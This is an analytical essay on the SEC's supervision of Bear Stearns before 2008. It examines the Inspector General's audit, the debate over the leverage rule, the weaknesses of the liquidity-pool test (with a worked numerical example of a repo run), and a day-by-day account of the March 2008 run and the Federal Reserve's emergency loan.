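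The working papers mattered because the SEC relied on the banks' internal auditors. Its rule required each bank to have outside accountants report on its risk controls, but Trading and Markets let the banks' own auditors do this instead. The division reasoned that the outside firms feared liability and would agree only to a box-ticking exercise, whereas internal auditors could judge whether the controls were any good. That may well be true, but it left a handful of inspectors depending on the banks' employees to assess those controls.

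### What the staff knew about Bear's mortgages

The audit began with a letter of 2 April 2008 from Senator Charles Grassley. The auditors spent five months on it and hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, to judge the technical questions. They read the monitors' memoranda and the banks' filings, interviewed staff at the SEC, the New York Fed and some of the banks, and traced what became of twenty problems that SEC staff had raised. They did not visit the banks to test their controls, and they accepted the banks' capital and liquidity figures without checking them. The SEC blacked out many of the details before publication, including most of the figures on Bear's mortgages, so outsiders can only partly check the auditors' reasoning.

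Trading and Markets knew before Bear joined the program that Bear's mortgage holdings had been growing for years, and the division's staff sometimes found that the holdings exceeded Bear's internal limits. The auditors found that the division made no effort to limit the holdings. The division answered that its job was to make sure Bear measured and controlled its risks, not to choose Bear's business strategy. It also said that its staff raised breaches of the limits with Bear's risk managers.

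This is a disagreement about what supervisors are for, and the division's position was reasonable. But that position gave the division reason to be demanding about the quality of Bear's controls, which the memoranda showed were weak where they mattered most. In 2006 Bear's risk managers specialized in exotic derivatives, while its business was concentrating in mortgages. The VaR figures that Bear reported to the SEC came from the risk managers' models, but its traders used different ones, so the SEC was reading about risks that the traders did not think they were taking. The team that checked the models was understaffed, and its head resigned in early 2007 as subprime losses were mounting.

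Kyle concluded that a review of Bear's mortgage models should have come before the subprime crisis broke out in February 2007, but was still unfinished when Bear collapsed. Trading and Markets disputed this, saying that Bear presented three completed reviews in September 2006, hired a new head of model checking in September 2007, and went through its other mortgage models by December 2007. Both accounts may be partly right, since a firm can finish some reviews without answering the main question. Even on the division's account, Bear spent much of 2007 without a permanent head of its model-checking team.

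In 2005 Bear showed the SEC a list of bad scenarios it proposed to test, most of them about home mortgages. Kyle found no documents showing that Bear ran them before 2007. In 2006 the monitors looked closely at problems in one of Bear's subsidiaries and, in Kyle's opinion, identified precisely the kinds of risk that became the American subprime crisis less than a year later. They did not press Bear to add a subprime collapse to its scenarios or to hold fewer subprime loans. Kyle also found no record of the monitors and Bear discussing the worst case, in which house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and nobody would buy mortgage securities.

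Trading and Markets replied that almost the entire banking industry had failed to foresee the scale of the housing collapse. That excuses the monitors for not predicting the crisis, but it does not explain why they left a scenario untested after seeing a small version of it at Bear.

In one case from the summer of 2007, the monitors had the facts but missed their importance. Bear had lent a large sum through repo to one of its two failing hedge funds, with mortgage securities as collateral. The fund had almost no other assets. If the securities fell below the value of the loan, Bear would take the whole loss, but the fund's investors would keep the gain if they rose. Kyle argued that Bear was therefore worse off than if it had owned the securities, and that it should have set aside at least as much capital as an owner would. He found no sign that the SEC had asked for this, and he thought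 the monitors should have used much tougher language about the loan in their memoranda to senior officials. Trading and Markets answered that the collateral was worth more than the loan and that Bear's capital charges exceeded the Basel requirement.

The auditors had not set out to find the cause of Bear's collapse, and they wrote that they had no specific evidence that the problems they listed had contributed to it. Bear might have failed even with excellent mortgage models, because its lenders withdrew their funding. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets also pointed out that by late September 2008 the insurer AIG, the bank IndyMac and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had failed or needed rescue, and the SEC had supervised none of them in this way. The findings are better evidence of how the SEC supervised Bear than of why Bear failed. They show that the SEC often recognized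 a risk and then did not insist on a remedy.

The division strongly criticized the audit, complaining that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part, that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers, and that they had treated informal notes as settled conclusions. The SEC Office of Inspector General replied that its auditors had spoken to the division's managers every week, and sometimes every day, and that the division had ignored two sets of written questions about the draft. Despite its objections, the division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

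### Offices that did not share their files

The SEC also had trouble moving information between its own offices. Its Division of Corporation Finance reviews the annual reports that companies publish for investors. Its review of the report Bear filed in February 2007 concentrated on subprime mortgages, and the reviewers sent Bear their questions on 27 September, more than seven months after the filing. Bear was due to reply by 12 October but obtained several extensions and answered on 31 January 2008. The second reviewer finished reading the answers on 2 April, two weeks after JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear.

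During those months, Trading and Markets was discussing the same mortgages with Bear at its regular meetings. Corporation Finance staff did not know what information Trading and Markets had, so they could not tell the auditors whether having it would have helped. The inspectors who still examined the banks' broker-dealers could not see it either. When Cox moved the group inspections in 2007, nobody followed up some of the problems earlier inspectors had found, because each office thought the other was doing so.

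Corporation Finance reasonably worried that using the files could reveal what a bank had told its supervisor, because it eventually publishes its questions to companies and some might be based on confidential data. It also noted that Bear had started to publish more about its subprime holdings in October 2007. Still, the offices belonged to one agency under one chairman, and they had not worked out who could see what. Passing the same data to the Federal Reserve, a separate institution, was unlikely to be easier.

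### Whether the 2004 rule removed a cap on borrowing

Many people blame the crisis on the program's founding rule. They say the SEC had long limited the investment banks' debts to 12 or 15 times their capital, and that abolishing the limit in 2004 allowed the banks to borrow 30 times their capital or more. Coffee (2009), a law professor, told the Senate that the banks increased their leverage dramatically after 2004 and depended on exemptions from the SEC to take such risks. Lee Pickard, a former director of Trading and Markets, had already blamed the losses at Bear and other large broker-dealers on too little capital and a lack of limits on debt.

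The SEC Office of Inspector General gave this account some support by citing the old rule alongside Bear's leverage of 33 to 1 and noting that the CSE program had no leverage limit. But the old rule, as the office itself described it, gave broker-dealers a choice of two tests. They could keep their debts below 15 times their net capital, or hold net capital of at least 2 percent of their "aggregate debit items", which are broadly the sums that customers owe them.

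Trading and Markets, then directed by Erik Sirri, replied that all the broker-dealers in the program used the second test, which had existed since 1975. The 2004 rule therefore could not have freed them from the first. Under the second test, a broker-dealer whose customers owed it $20 billion needed $400 million of net capital, however much it had borrowed for its own trading. Instead, the deductions for the securities it owned restrained that trading.

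The popular account also confuses the broker-dealer with the group it belonged to. Both tests applied to the broker-dealer. The ratio of 33 to 1 is for Bear as a whole, including the parent company and its unregulated affiliates. The SEC had no program for supervising investment banks at that level until 2004, and it had never set a cap on group leverage that it could remove.

A rise in leverage after 2004 would not prove that the SEC's exemption caused it, since banks can borrow more for many reasons. The audit's chart starts only in August 2006, too late to compare leverage before and after the exemption. GAO's *Financial Crisis Highlights Need to Improve Oversight of Leverage at Financial Institutions* (2009) cites studies suggesting that leverage rose steadily in the financial sector before the crisis. An exemption for seven firms cannot be the main reason for a rise across the sector.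 The GAO report also concludes that no single theory is likely to explain the crisis fully.

A narrower criticism still holds. The new method could let a broker-dealer support more trading with the same capital, which was part of its appeal to the banks. And when the SEC began supervising whole groups, it chose not to limit their leverage, although banking regulators had such a limit. Trading and Markets argued that a leverage ratio is crude because it counts a dollar of government bonds the same as a dollar of risky shares, misses much of the risk in derivatives, and encourages banks to move assets off their books. These are good reasons not to rely on a leverage limit alone, but such a limit would at least not have depended on Bear's models, which the SEC had reason to distrust.

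### Whether voluntary supervision could have worked

On 26 September 2008, as the SEC was closing the program, Cox (2008) said in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* that it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to leave whenever they wanted had weakened the program from the start. He attributed the auditors' main findings to the lack of a law that put any agency in charge of the investment banks' parent companies. Although Trading and Markets claimed broad authority, it also told the auditors that the banks' freedom to leave caused tension whenever the SEC wanted to be stricter.

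However, a bank that quit would have lost the favorable capital treatment and would have had to find another way to satisfy the Europeans. The published audit mentions no bank that threatened to leave. Many of the failures the auditors described also had nothing to do with the banks' consent. The SEC needed no new law to finish its inspections, track the problems it found or let its own offices read each other's files.

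The SEC also ran a compulsory program, which it managed less well. After Drexel Burnham Lambert failed in 1990, Congress authorized the SEC to collect information on the parent companies and affiliates of broker-dealers. Drexel's parent had taken about $220 million from its broker-dealer in roughly three weeks without the SEC's knowledge. Rules that took effect in 1992, and that the SEC still called temporary sixteen years later, required broker-dealers to report every quarter if they belonged to larger groups and had at least $20 million of capital. In a companion audit, the SEC Office of Inspector General found that nearly a third of the firms had failed to file and that the SEC had not enforced the requirement. The SEC studied in detail the reports of six of the 146 firms on its list. One full-time specialist and a part-time accountant managed the program.

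Regulators with stronger legal powers evidently had similar trouble correcting the problems they found. GAO reviewed examination records from a limited number of financial institutions, including some under banking regulators, and found that supervisors had identified numerous weaknesses in risk management before the crisis began.

Cox's argument is most convincing for demands that would have cost a bank substantial money. The banks voluntarily gave the SEC a great deal of information, including daily figures on Bear's liquidity. Telling Bear to sell mortgages in 2006, when they were among its most profitable businesses, would have strained this voluntary arrangement much more, and the SEC had reason to avoid the fight because Bear could end its supervision. The SEC never tried, so nobody knows whether Bear would have complied.

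## The liquidity test that Bear Stearns passed

The SEC required Bear Stearns to keep a minimum amount of cash but never limited how many mortgages it could own. On 6 March 2008 Bear reported more than four times the minimum. A week later it told the authorities that it was about to fail. The SEC had written its rule for a bank that loses its unsecured funding over a year, but Bear lost its repo lenders within days.

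### What the rule assumed

Investment banks could not borrow at the discount window, so the SEC expected them to hold enough cash to meet their own needs. Sirri (2008) described the official standard in *Testimony Concerning Oversight of Risk Management at Investment Banks*, which was that the parent company had to be able to meet its expected payments in a stressed market for at least a year without any access to unsecured funding.

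*Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (Cox, 2008) set out the assumptions behind this standard four days after JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear. Under these assumptions, the parent company gets no new unsecured loans, has to repay the old ones as they fall due, and does not sell assets to raise cash. It also cannot use cash held in its broker-dealers or other regulated subsidiaries, because their regulators would probably not let money out in a crisis.

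Those assumptions are strict. The rule was much more lenient about repo, because it assumed that lenders would keep lending against the bank's securities, though possibly on worse terms. In *Testimony Concerning Lessons Learned in Risk Management Oversight at Federal Financial Regulators*, Sirri (2009) said that the banks' procedures included a stressed haircut, an estimate of what a prudent lender would lend in a bad market. But the FCIC found that before the run on Bear, none of the SEC's scenarios had included a bank losing access to secured funding. Sirri told the commission that the SEC had never expected an investment bank to be unable to borrow against high-quality collateral such as Treasury securities.

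The SEC also set a minimum in dollars. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the SEC and Britain's Financial Services Authority agreed in April 2006 that each investment bank in the program must hold $10 billion in cash or highly liquid securities. They set Bear's minimum lower, at $5 billion, because it was the smallest of these banks. These minimums did not rise with a bank's overnight borrowing. In August 2007, $5 billion would have repaid between 7 and 10 percent of what Bear borrowed overnight.

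### What was in the pool

The best description of Bear's pool is the SEC's *Bear Stearns Liquidity Pool Inspection* (2007), a memo by staff who visited the bank's treasury department. The memo is dated 4 March 2007, but the inspectors mention events from January and March 2008, including Bear's collapse, so the year must be a mistake.

Bear kept most of the pool in money market funds, which paid better than bank deposits and returned cash overnight. It left the separate pools of three regulated subsidiaries out of the parent's figure. It also left out its credit lines. It had $6 billion to $8 billion of committed unsecured lines from 15 to 20 banks, about $3 billion of secured lines, and a $1.5 billion account at Citibank for emergencies late in the day. Bear's staff told the inspectors that in a bad market the banks would probably not lend the full amount of the unsecured lines, so it was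 sensible not to count them.

By this definition Bear had $7.6 billion in May 2007 and $21 billion on 5 and 6 March 2008. The increase was uneven. Cox's figures show $8.4 billion on 31 January 2008, $17 billion on 6 February, $15 billion on 22 February and $19 billion by the end of that month. After the rescue, the SEC told investors that Bear's liquidity position had been "relatively stable", although the pool had doubled in the six days to 6 February.

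Bear raised no new equity in 2007 or 2008, so the extra cash did not come from selling shares. Cox did not explain where it came from. The source matters because a bank may have to repay overnight borrowing the next morning.

### A bank that passes and then runs out of cash

An invented bank shows how the test could give a comforting answer. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| What the bank owns | | How the bank pays for it | |
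|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity pool | 18 | Overnight repo | 49 |
| Securities pledged in overnight repo | 50 | Unsecured debt due within a year | 15 |
| Assets that are hard to sell | 32 | Long-term debt | 26 |
| | | Equity | 10 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

In the official scenario, the bank cannot replace its unsecured debt, so it repays $15 billion from the pool over the year. Its repo lenders renew their loans every night, so the bank never has to find the $49 billion. It passes the test with $3 billion left in the pool.

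Now suppose lenders become nervous about the bank and raise their haircuts from 2 percent to 10 percent. They will lend only $45 billion against the same $50 billion of securities, so the bank has to pay back $4 billion, and the pool falls to $14 billion. Then the lenders of a third of the remaining $45 billion withdraw, and the bank owes them $15 billion, which is $1 billion more than the pool holds. This could happen within a few days, before any of the unsecured debt falls due.

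The departing lenders return the collateral, which at a 10 percent haircut is worth about $16.7 billion. If the securities are Treasury bonds, the bank can sell some that afternoon and survive, but if they are mortgage securities that nobody wants to buy or lend against, it may have to default while still holding them. The official scenario left out how easily the bank could sell the collateral because it assumed that lenders would stay and that the bank would sell nothing.

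The stressed haircut that Sirri described would have made the test harder to pass. This bank has $3 billion to spare, so it still passes at a haircut of up to 8 percent. At 10 percent it also fails the official test, by $1 billion. But a higher haircut represents lenders who keep lending on worse terms, so the SEC would still have needed a separate assumption about how many would stop lending, however high it set the haircut.

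### How borrowing through repo filled the pool

Bear was meanwhile moving its borrowing into the category that the test treated as safe. Friedman (2010), who had overseen the desk that arranged repo for Bear's bond business, reported in *Testimony of Paul Friedman Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* that Bear cut its short-term unsecured borrowing from $25.8 billion at the end of its 2006 financial year to $11.6 billion at the end of 2007. Commercial paper, which was part of that total, fell from $20.7 billion to $3.9 billion. Repo replaced most of the lost unsecured borrowing.

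Bear shared the common view that lenders with good collateral were less likely to leave. Bear's treasurer, Robert Upton, and his colleague John Stacconi explained to the firm's finance chief on 14 June 2007 that the change also produced a larger liquidity pool (Upton and Stacconi 2007, *Liquidity Pool*). Bear had been raising long-term debt to cover possible future payments, and in the meantime used the cash to buy corporate bonds and other securities for its trading business. It would now pay for nearly all of those securities with repo and keep the cash from the long-term debt in the parent company's pool.

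Suppose a bank owns $10 billion of corporate bonds that it bought with long-term debt. It pledges them in repo at a 2 percent haircut and adds the $9.8 billion it receives to its liquidity pool. The bank has the same bonds and the same capital as before, but it now owes $9.8 billion to repo lenders. If they don't renew the loans, the bank repays them from the pool and takes back the bonds, and the pool returns to its original size.

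This was still an improvement in one respect, because a bank that borrows before a crisis does not have to find new repo lenders during one. Upton and Stacconi noted that Bear would also not have to alarm the market by suddenly drawing on its bank lines or pledging new collateral. But to tell how safe the bank was, a supervisor would have had to compare the size of the pool with the amount of repo due for renewal the next morning. The SEC's inspectors recorded that when Bear had cash left over at the end of the day, its treasury kept it instead of repaying secured loans, which made the pool larger.

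Upton and Stacconi also calculated how large the pool should be by adding up the payments that Bear might have to make under stress, using figures from 30 April 2007.

| What the cash was for | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Higher haircuts on repo | 5.7 |
| Loans that Bear had promised to companies but not yet paid out | 5.4 |
| Excess collateral on derivatives contracts | 2.0 |
| A general margin of safety | 2.0 |
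| Replacing bank guarantees used as deposits at clearing houses and exchanges | 1.2 |
| Securities that Bear had funded internally, using its customers' short sales | 0.9 |
| A reserve for a derivatives subsidiary | 0.3 |
| More derivatives collateral if rating agencies downgraded Bear | 0.1 |
| Total | 17.6 |

The total was more than twice the $7.6 billion that Bear had in May and more than three times its official minimum. Upton and Stacconi compared the proposed pool with those of two rivals, measuring each as a share of the firm's equity and long-term debt. Bear's share would have been 24.5 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for Lehman Brothers and 29.3 percent for Goldman Sachs. The $7.6 billion it had in May was about 11 percent.

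Bear's treasury department therefore thought the bank needed far more cash than the SEC required. But like the SEC, it assumed that repo lenders would keep renewing their loans. The largest item in the table is for lenders who demand more collateral, and no item covers lenders who refuse to renew.

### What Bear tested for itself

The SEC's auditors found that more than a year before Bear failed, it had developed a separate, more cautious analysis of the cash it would receive and pay out on each of the next 60 days. This analysis did not assume that secured funding would always be available. It did count on the bank's existing credit lines, but Bear planned to count unused lines only where the lender had made a binding commitment. Bear also planned to extend the analysis to a full year.

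The auditors thought 60 days was a much more realistic period than a year. A bank with enough cash to cover twelve months of maturing bonds may still fail in the first week of a run. A bank also needs about 60 days to raise new equity in an orderly way.

In November 2006 Bear started looking for secured loans that its lenders could not withdraw overnight. Some were "evergreen" loans, which renew automatically until the lender gives notice. A lender on a six-month evergreen loan has to give six months' notice to get its money back. Friedman said that in the first half of 2007 Bear borrowed for six months or more against home loans and privately issued mortgage securities, and mostly kept its short-term repo for Treasury securities and bonds of government-sponsored agencies. SEC staff believed these efforts helped Bear through the summer of 2007, when its two hedge funds collapsed.

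The longer loans then became hard to get. According to Friedman, repo lenders began shortening their loans and asking all borrowers for better collateral in about August 2007. The FCIC found that the fund manager Fidelity limited its total lending to Bear and shortened its loans, and that from October State Street Global Advisors, another large fund manager, would lend to Bear only overnight. Bear's chief executive, James Cayne, asked Citigroup and JPMorgan for credit lines, but neither provided one, though both had expressed interest.

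A supervisor could have used this information. When a lender gives notice on a six-month evergreen loan, the bank knows the date it will lose the money, and the SEC could know it too. The auditors asked Trading and Markets whether it had known of any lenders ending such loans to Bear, but they were unable to find out.

The SEC was watching Bear Stearns's liquidity pool. In the last quarter of 2007, when Bear reported its first loss, SEC staff saw "no evidence of any deterioration in the firm's liquidity position" and described the pool as stable. They were right about the pool, but the lenders whose loans had helped to fill it were shortening their terms, and the official test did not reflect that.

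### The day the pool fell below $5 billion

The auditors wrote that Bear was "continuously compliant" with its $5 billion minimum, but the SEC's inspectors recorded a breach. On or about 29 January 2008, an entry in the books of one of Bear's two broker-dealers mistakenly showed that the parent company owed it $3 billion, when the broker-dealer actually owed the parent that amount. The parent paid, which reduced its liquidity pool to $4.8 billion, and Bear had to notify the SEC and other regulators.

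Other records support the inspectors' account. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report also describes an accounting error that Upton reported to the SEC on a Wednesday in January. Its notes cite an email about Bear from Matthew Eichner, an SEC supervisor, dated Wednesday, 30 January 2008. Cox's published figures start the next day, with the pool back at $8.4 billion.

By the SEC's definition, Bear was briefly $200 million below the minimum, so "continuously" is wrong. The pool consisted of cash at the parent, and the SEC excluded cash at a broker-dealer because the parent might not be able to get it back in a crisis. The auditors, who had not checked Bear's figures, may have missed the episode or regarded it as a bookkeeping error that did not count. The second view has some merit, since the $3 billion never left the group and Bear soon corrected the mistake.

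The shortfall was trivial. It matters more that without the mistake Bear would have had only about $7.8 billion, less than half of what its treasurer had recommended seven months earlier. Some of the possible payments in his calculation may have shrunk by then, but probably not by half. Stacconi also told the inspectors that if Bear had noticed the problem in time, it would have paid the broker-dealer just enough to bring the pool down to the $5 billion minimum. He was evidently willing to hold no more than that.

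Bear began sending the SEC daily liquidity reports in August 2007, but by this time it was sending them only once a week. After the error, the SEC restored daily reporting, and Eichner began to receive a summary of the parent's cash at the end of each day.

Those summaries came from a weak system. The inspectors called the management of the pool "manually intensive and prone to errors". Bear's treasury had no written policies for supervising the work, and the guidelines for investing the pool were still a draft. Staff checked the daily cash report against the accounts for large discrepancies, but did most of the detailed checking at the end of the month. Bear was still building software that could accurately forecast the next day's cash needs. SEC staff who inspected the pool in early March nevertheless found "no significant issues", according to the FCIC. They may have meant only that the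 cash was there, not that Bear could keep track of it in a bad week.

### Whether a better test was possible

By the evening of 13 March, Bear's liquidity pool was down to $2 billion. Sirri told the Senate a year later that no parent company's liquidity pool can withstand a run, and that supervisors had not realized a well-capitalized securities firm with good assets could suffer one. The SEC's auditors thought the rule was wrong because its one-year period was too long and because secured loans are not automatically available under stress. In their view, Bear had recognized both problems by November 2006.

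Sirri's first point is correct for a complete run. The invented bank above would need $49 billion in cash to repay all its repo, and a bank that kept so much cash would have little reason to borrow it. But a supervisor can still learn a lot by testing for a partial run. If the SEC had assumed that haircuts would rise to 10 percent and that lenders would then withdraw a third of the remaining repo, it would have found the invented bank $1 billion short, and could have told it to hold more cash, borrow for longer or pledge fewer mortgage securities overnight. Sirri had testified in June 2008 that the SEC could make a bank enlarge its pool, and that it had done so in the previous two years. By then the SEC and the Federal Reserve had written new scenarios that included a substantial loss of secured funding, so such a test was feasible.

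Friedman was more pessimistic than Sirri, testifying that no change in Bear's funding would have prevented the run. Soon after the collapse he had thought that raising equity in late 2007 or early 2008 might have saved the bank, but he changed his mind when much larger firms got into trouble that autumn. He had helped to run Bear's funding, so he had an interest in believing this. His argument is still reasonable, since Bear might well have failed in the autumn of 2008 whatever it had done in 2007. But that doesn't mean it had to fail in March, over a few days, with the Federal Reserve learning about its finances at night. More cash or longer loans might have given it some more weeks, although the morning unwind limited the benefit of longer loans.

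Sirri's second point, that nobody foresaw a run on a sound firm with good collateral, is harder to judge. Bear's search for committed loans shows that it thought secured funding might disappear, but not that it expected lenders to refuse the best collateral. Friedman said that Bear could not reasonably have anticipated such a refusal, and Upton and Stacconi were recommending repo in June 2007 because they thought it safer. The auditors overstated this evidence when they wrote that Bear was "well aware" of the rule's flaws.

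The SEC did have a warning from inside Bear about weaker collateral. The SEC's *Bear Stearns Packet Dated May 30, Meeting held on June 20* contains staff notes from a 2007 meeting with Bear's risk managers, held while Bear's hedge funds were collapsing. Lenders were cutting off funding to one of the funds, by raising haircuts or not renewing their repo, even though it had not defaulted or missed a demand for more collateral. The staff asked whether other hedge funds might run into the same trouble, but their notes do not mention the possibility that it could happen to Bear, which was using repo to fund its own mortgage securities.

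By the autumn of 2007 the SEC had good reason to test what would happen if lenders refused collateral that Bear could value only with its own models. Bear was borrowing against such assets, and the FCIC found that the amount exceeded its equity. The SEC could reasonably have gone on assuming that Bear would be able to borrow against Treasury bonds, because an investment bank with Treasuries is a much stronger borrower than a hedge fund full of subprime assets.

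According to Kyle, the finance professor who advised the auditors, whether a liquidity test can assume that secured funding will be available depends on the central bank. A bank that can always borrow from the central bank against its securities does not need to arrange committed loans in advance, so the assumption is appropriate. The investment banks had no such assurance from the Federal Reserve, which was the reason the SEC had given for making them hold a liquidity pool.

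## What each agency knew during the run on Bear Stearns, 10 to 16 March 2008

Bear Stearns had about $18 billion in its liquidity pool on Monday 10 March and $2 billion by Thursday night. The SEC followed the pool every day. The Federal Reserve got its information piecemeal from the SEC, from traders and finally from Bear's chief executive, Alan Schwartz. On Friday morning the Fed lent Bear $12.9 billion against securities that its staff had never examined before Thursday night.

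The pool figures below come from Cox's letter of 20 March. Most of the rest comes from the FCIC and Geithner's testimony.

| Day | Pool, $ billion | What the SEC knew | What the Federal Reserve knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10 | 18.1 | Bear's repo lenders had all renewed, but might not keep doing so | Rumours of funding trouble; a falling share price | The Federal Reserve approved a plan to lend Treasury securities to dealers |
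| Tue 11 | 11.5 | Hedge funds wanted to get out of trades with Bear | The same, from its market contacts | The New York Fed told the SEC about the hedge funds; the Federal Reserve announced its plan |
| Wed 12 | 12.4 | Some large money market funds might not renew their loans the next day | Bear had less cash, but the SEC called its capital "fine"; Schwartz was worried about repo lenders | The Federal Reserve Board asked the SEC for Bear's latest figures |
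| Thu 13 | 2.0 | Bear could not operate normally on Friday | Bear planned to file for bankruptcy in the morning | The SEC discussed a bankruptcy filing with Bear; the New York Fed sent examiners |
| Fri 14 | Out of cash by evening | Bear's broker-dealers still met their capital rules | What the examiners and JPMorgan could tell it about the collateral | The Federal Reserve lent $12.9 billion through JPMorgan |
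| Sat 15 and Sun 16 | No figure | Bear had to find a buyer or file for bankruptcy | JPMorgan did not want to take on all of Bear's mortgage assets | The Federal Reserve agreed to lend $30 billion towards a sale, and opened a lending program to all primary dealers |

### Where the figures differ

Cox gave two figures for Bear's liquidity pool on both Monday and Tuesday. The second set, "adjusted for customer protection rule", was $15.1 billion for Monday and $15.8 billion for Tuesday. The rule requires broker-dealers to keep their customers' cash separate from their own. Cox did not explain the adjustment, but it probably concerned timing. When a hedge fund withdrew its cash, Bear had to pay at once but, according to the New Bagehot Project, could need up to two days to get the matching money out of the protected account. The unadjusted figure would therefore understate the pool on a day of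 heavy withdrawals.

When the run began depends on which figures are used. In the unadjusted figures, Bear's cash fell by $6.6 billion on Tuesday and recovered a little on Wednesday. In the adjusted figures, it rose slightly on Tuesday, and the first big loss came on Wednesday if that day's figure of $12.4 billion needed no adjustment. On Tuesday night, an official had reason to be alarmed if they saw only the unadjusted figures, but could reasonably have waited if they saw the adjusted ones.

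The SEC's public statements were more reassuring than its own data. On Friday 14 March, the SEC (2008) announced that Bear had held over $17 billion in cash and other liquid assets "as of March 11". In questions and answers for investors, the SEC specified the morning of 11 March. According to Cox's letter, Bear's liquidity pool fell from over $18 billion that morning to $11.5 billion by the end of the day, a drop that Friday's statement did not mention.

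*Liquidity Development* (2008), a blog's copy of what appears to be a Bear Stearns filing, puts the parent company's liquidity at $17.3 billion on 29 February, compared with Cox's figure of $19 billion. It also records that on Wednesday 12 March Bear told the public its liquidity was "largely unchanged since the beginning of the year". Cox's unadjusted figures show that the pool had already shrunk by almost a third since Monday.

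The FCIC found that Bear lost $16 billion in four days, but it took its daily figures from the SEC, so its finding does not settle any of this.

### Monday to Wednesday

Bear's share price began to fall on Monday morning. Vanity Fair (2008) reports that Bear's finance chief, Samuel Molinaro, called his trading desks and heard a rumor that the firm was running out of cash, which he thought was crazy. The same day, the rating agency Moody's downgraded some mortgage securities that Bear had issued. According to Bear's former treasurer, Robert Upton, news services shortened this to "Moody's Downgrades Bear Stearns".

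SEC staff noted that "everything rolled" on Monday, meaning that all the repo lenders had renewed their loans, but that this would "probably not continue". They were right, and Bear ran out of money three days later.

On Tuesday the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend Treasury securities to dealers, who could borrow against them more easily than against mortgage securities. The lending would not start for more than two weeks. Some investors took the announcement as a sign that Bear was in trouble, and one well-known analyst told clients that Bear's problems might have strongly influenced it. On Wednesday Bear's lawyers asked the New York Fed to start the lending early, but the program was not ready.

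Meanwhile, Brian Peters of the New York Fed told Matthew Eichner at the SEC that hedge funds were asking other dealers to take over their derivatives contracts with Bear. Such transfers are routine, and each needs the consent of the firm whose counterparty would change. On Tuesday, Hayman Capital, a Texas hedge fund, wanted to transfer a small contract with Goldman Sachs to Bear, which had offered the best price. Goldman refused by email. The next morning it explained, "We do not want to face Bear", and then reversed its decision within the hour. By then, traders had heard that Goldman would not deal with Bear.

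On Wednesday Jim Embersit of the Federal Reserve Board also asked the SEC directly about Bear's liquidity. The SEC told him how much cash Bear had left, which was less than at the start of the week, and added that Bear had suffered no notable losses and that its capital was "fine". The cash figure was the important number, and the assurance about capital had little bearing on whether Bear could pay its lenders on Friday.

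That evening the SEC learned that some large money market funds, including Fidelity and Mellon, "might be hesitant to roll some funding tomorrow". Its staff thought the amounts were "very manageable" but worried about the signal this would send to other lenders. Schwartz called Geithner the same night to ask how flexible the Federal Reserve could be if some repo lenders withdrew.

Eichner and his colleague Michael Macchiaroli told the FCIC that they had expected Bear to keep borrowing through repo, though on worse terms. They knew that lenders were nervous but misjudged how fast those lenders would leave. The Tech (2008), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore overstated the regulators' ignorance when it reported after the Senate hearing in April that they had been "unaware of Bear's precarious health".

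The Federal Reserve had less information, but after Schwartz's call it had about a day to get more. In his testimony, Geithner mentions no examiners at Bear before Thursday night. Sending examiners on Thursday morning might have caused alarm if traders had found out, but it would have given the New York Fed a working day to look at the collateral.

### The Thursday evening call

On Thursday Bear's liquidity pool fell by $10.4 billion, or 84 percent. Upton told the FCIC that some repo lenders would no longer lend to Bear even against Treasury securities. The Tech reported that regulators learned of the planned bankruptcy that afternoon, but the FCIC says Bear warned the SEC in the evening.

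Geithner then joined a conference call with the SEC, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury. SEC staff reported that Bear did not have enough funding to meet its obligations and had concluded that it would have to file for bankruptcy the next morning. The staff agreed, and planned to spend the evening discussing with the firm what kind of filing would be appropriate.

The SEC could accept a bankruptcy more easily than the Federal Reserve could, because its main duty was to protect investors. The rules separating customers' money from the firm's were meant to work even if the firm failed. Cox told the Senate Banking Committee that Bear's customers would have been fully protected "with or without a bankruptcy", and that the danger to the wider financial system lay far beyond the SEC's mandate. The Federal Reserve was worried about that danger. The SEC had spent years collecting information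 about Bear for a different purpose, so even with all the SEC's files, the Federal Reserve would still have had a lot to find out about who else a default would hurt.

Staff in New York and Washington worked through the night on the effects of a default, and the New York Fed sent examiners to read the books at Bear, whose headquarters were a few miles away on Madison Avenue. Michael Silva, Geithner's chief of staff, later recalled answering "I don't know. Google it" when one of the New York Fed's supervisors asked where Bear's offices were.

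Bear's directors were meeting at the same time. The New Bagehot Project, which draws on the minutes, reports that Schwartz expected to have $5 billion on Friday morning but to be overdrawn by $3 billion at Citibank. The net $2 billion matches the figure in Cox's letter. Bear expected to pay out $12 billion to $15 billion over two days. Schwartz warned the directors that its $2.8 billion in unsecured credit lines might not be enough. Selling securities would not help, because buyers had three business days to pay.

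Schwartz had also asked Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, for a credit line. Dimon refused to help without government support, because JPMorgan had its own exposure to mortgages.

The New York Fed had no supervisory records of its own on Bear, so it began by estimating how large a gap Bear's failure would leave in the payments system and how much collateral Bear had. That night it also found large amounts of credit default swaps on Bear, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. If Bear had gone bankrupt, the firms that had sold the swaps would have had to pay at once, and some might have had to sell assets quickly to do so.

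### The loan of 14 March

At 5 a.m. on Friday the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury held another call to decide whether to lend to Bear or let it file for bankruptcy and try to limit the damage. Officials disagreed, with Dudley of the New York Fed and Meg McConnell, a close adviser to Geithner, opposing the loan. Bernanke told Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson that he would go ahead only if the Treasury would protect the Federal Reserve from losses. Paulson answered, "I'm prepared to do anything", and President Bush gave his approval, but the Treasury never provided a guarantee.

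The New York Fed lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan, which lent it on to Bear. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, took the idea from the "Doomsday Book", a binder on the Fed's emergency powers that he had helped to write. Lending through a bank let the New York Fed use the discount window, for which it already had procedures. The Federal Reserve Board still invoked Section 13(3), because the collateral belonged to Bear and JPMorgan would not have to repay the loan if Bear defaulted.

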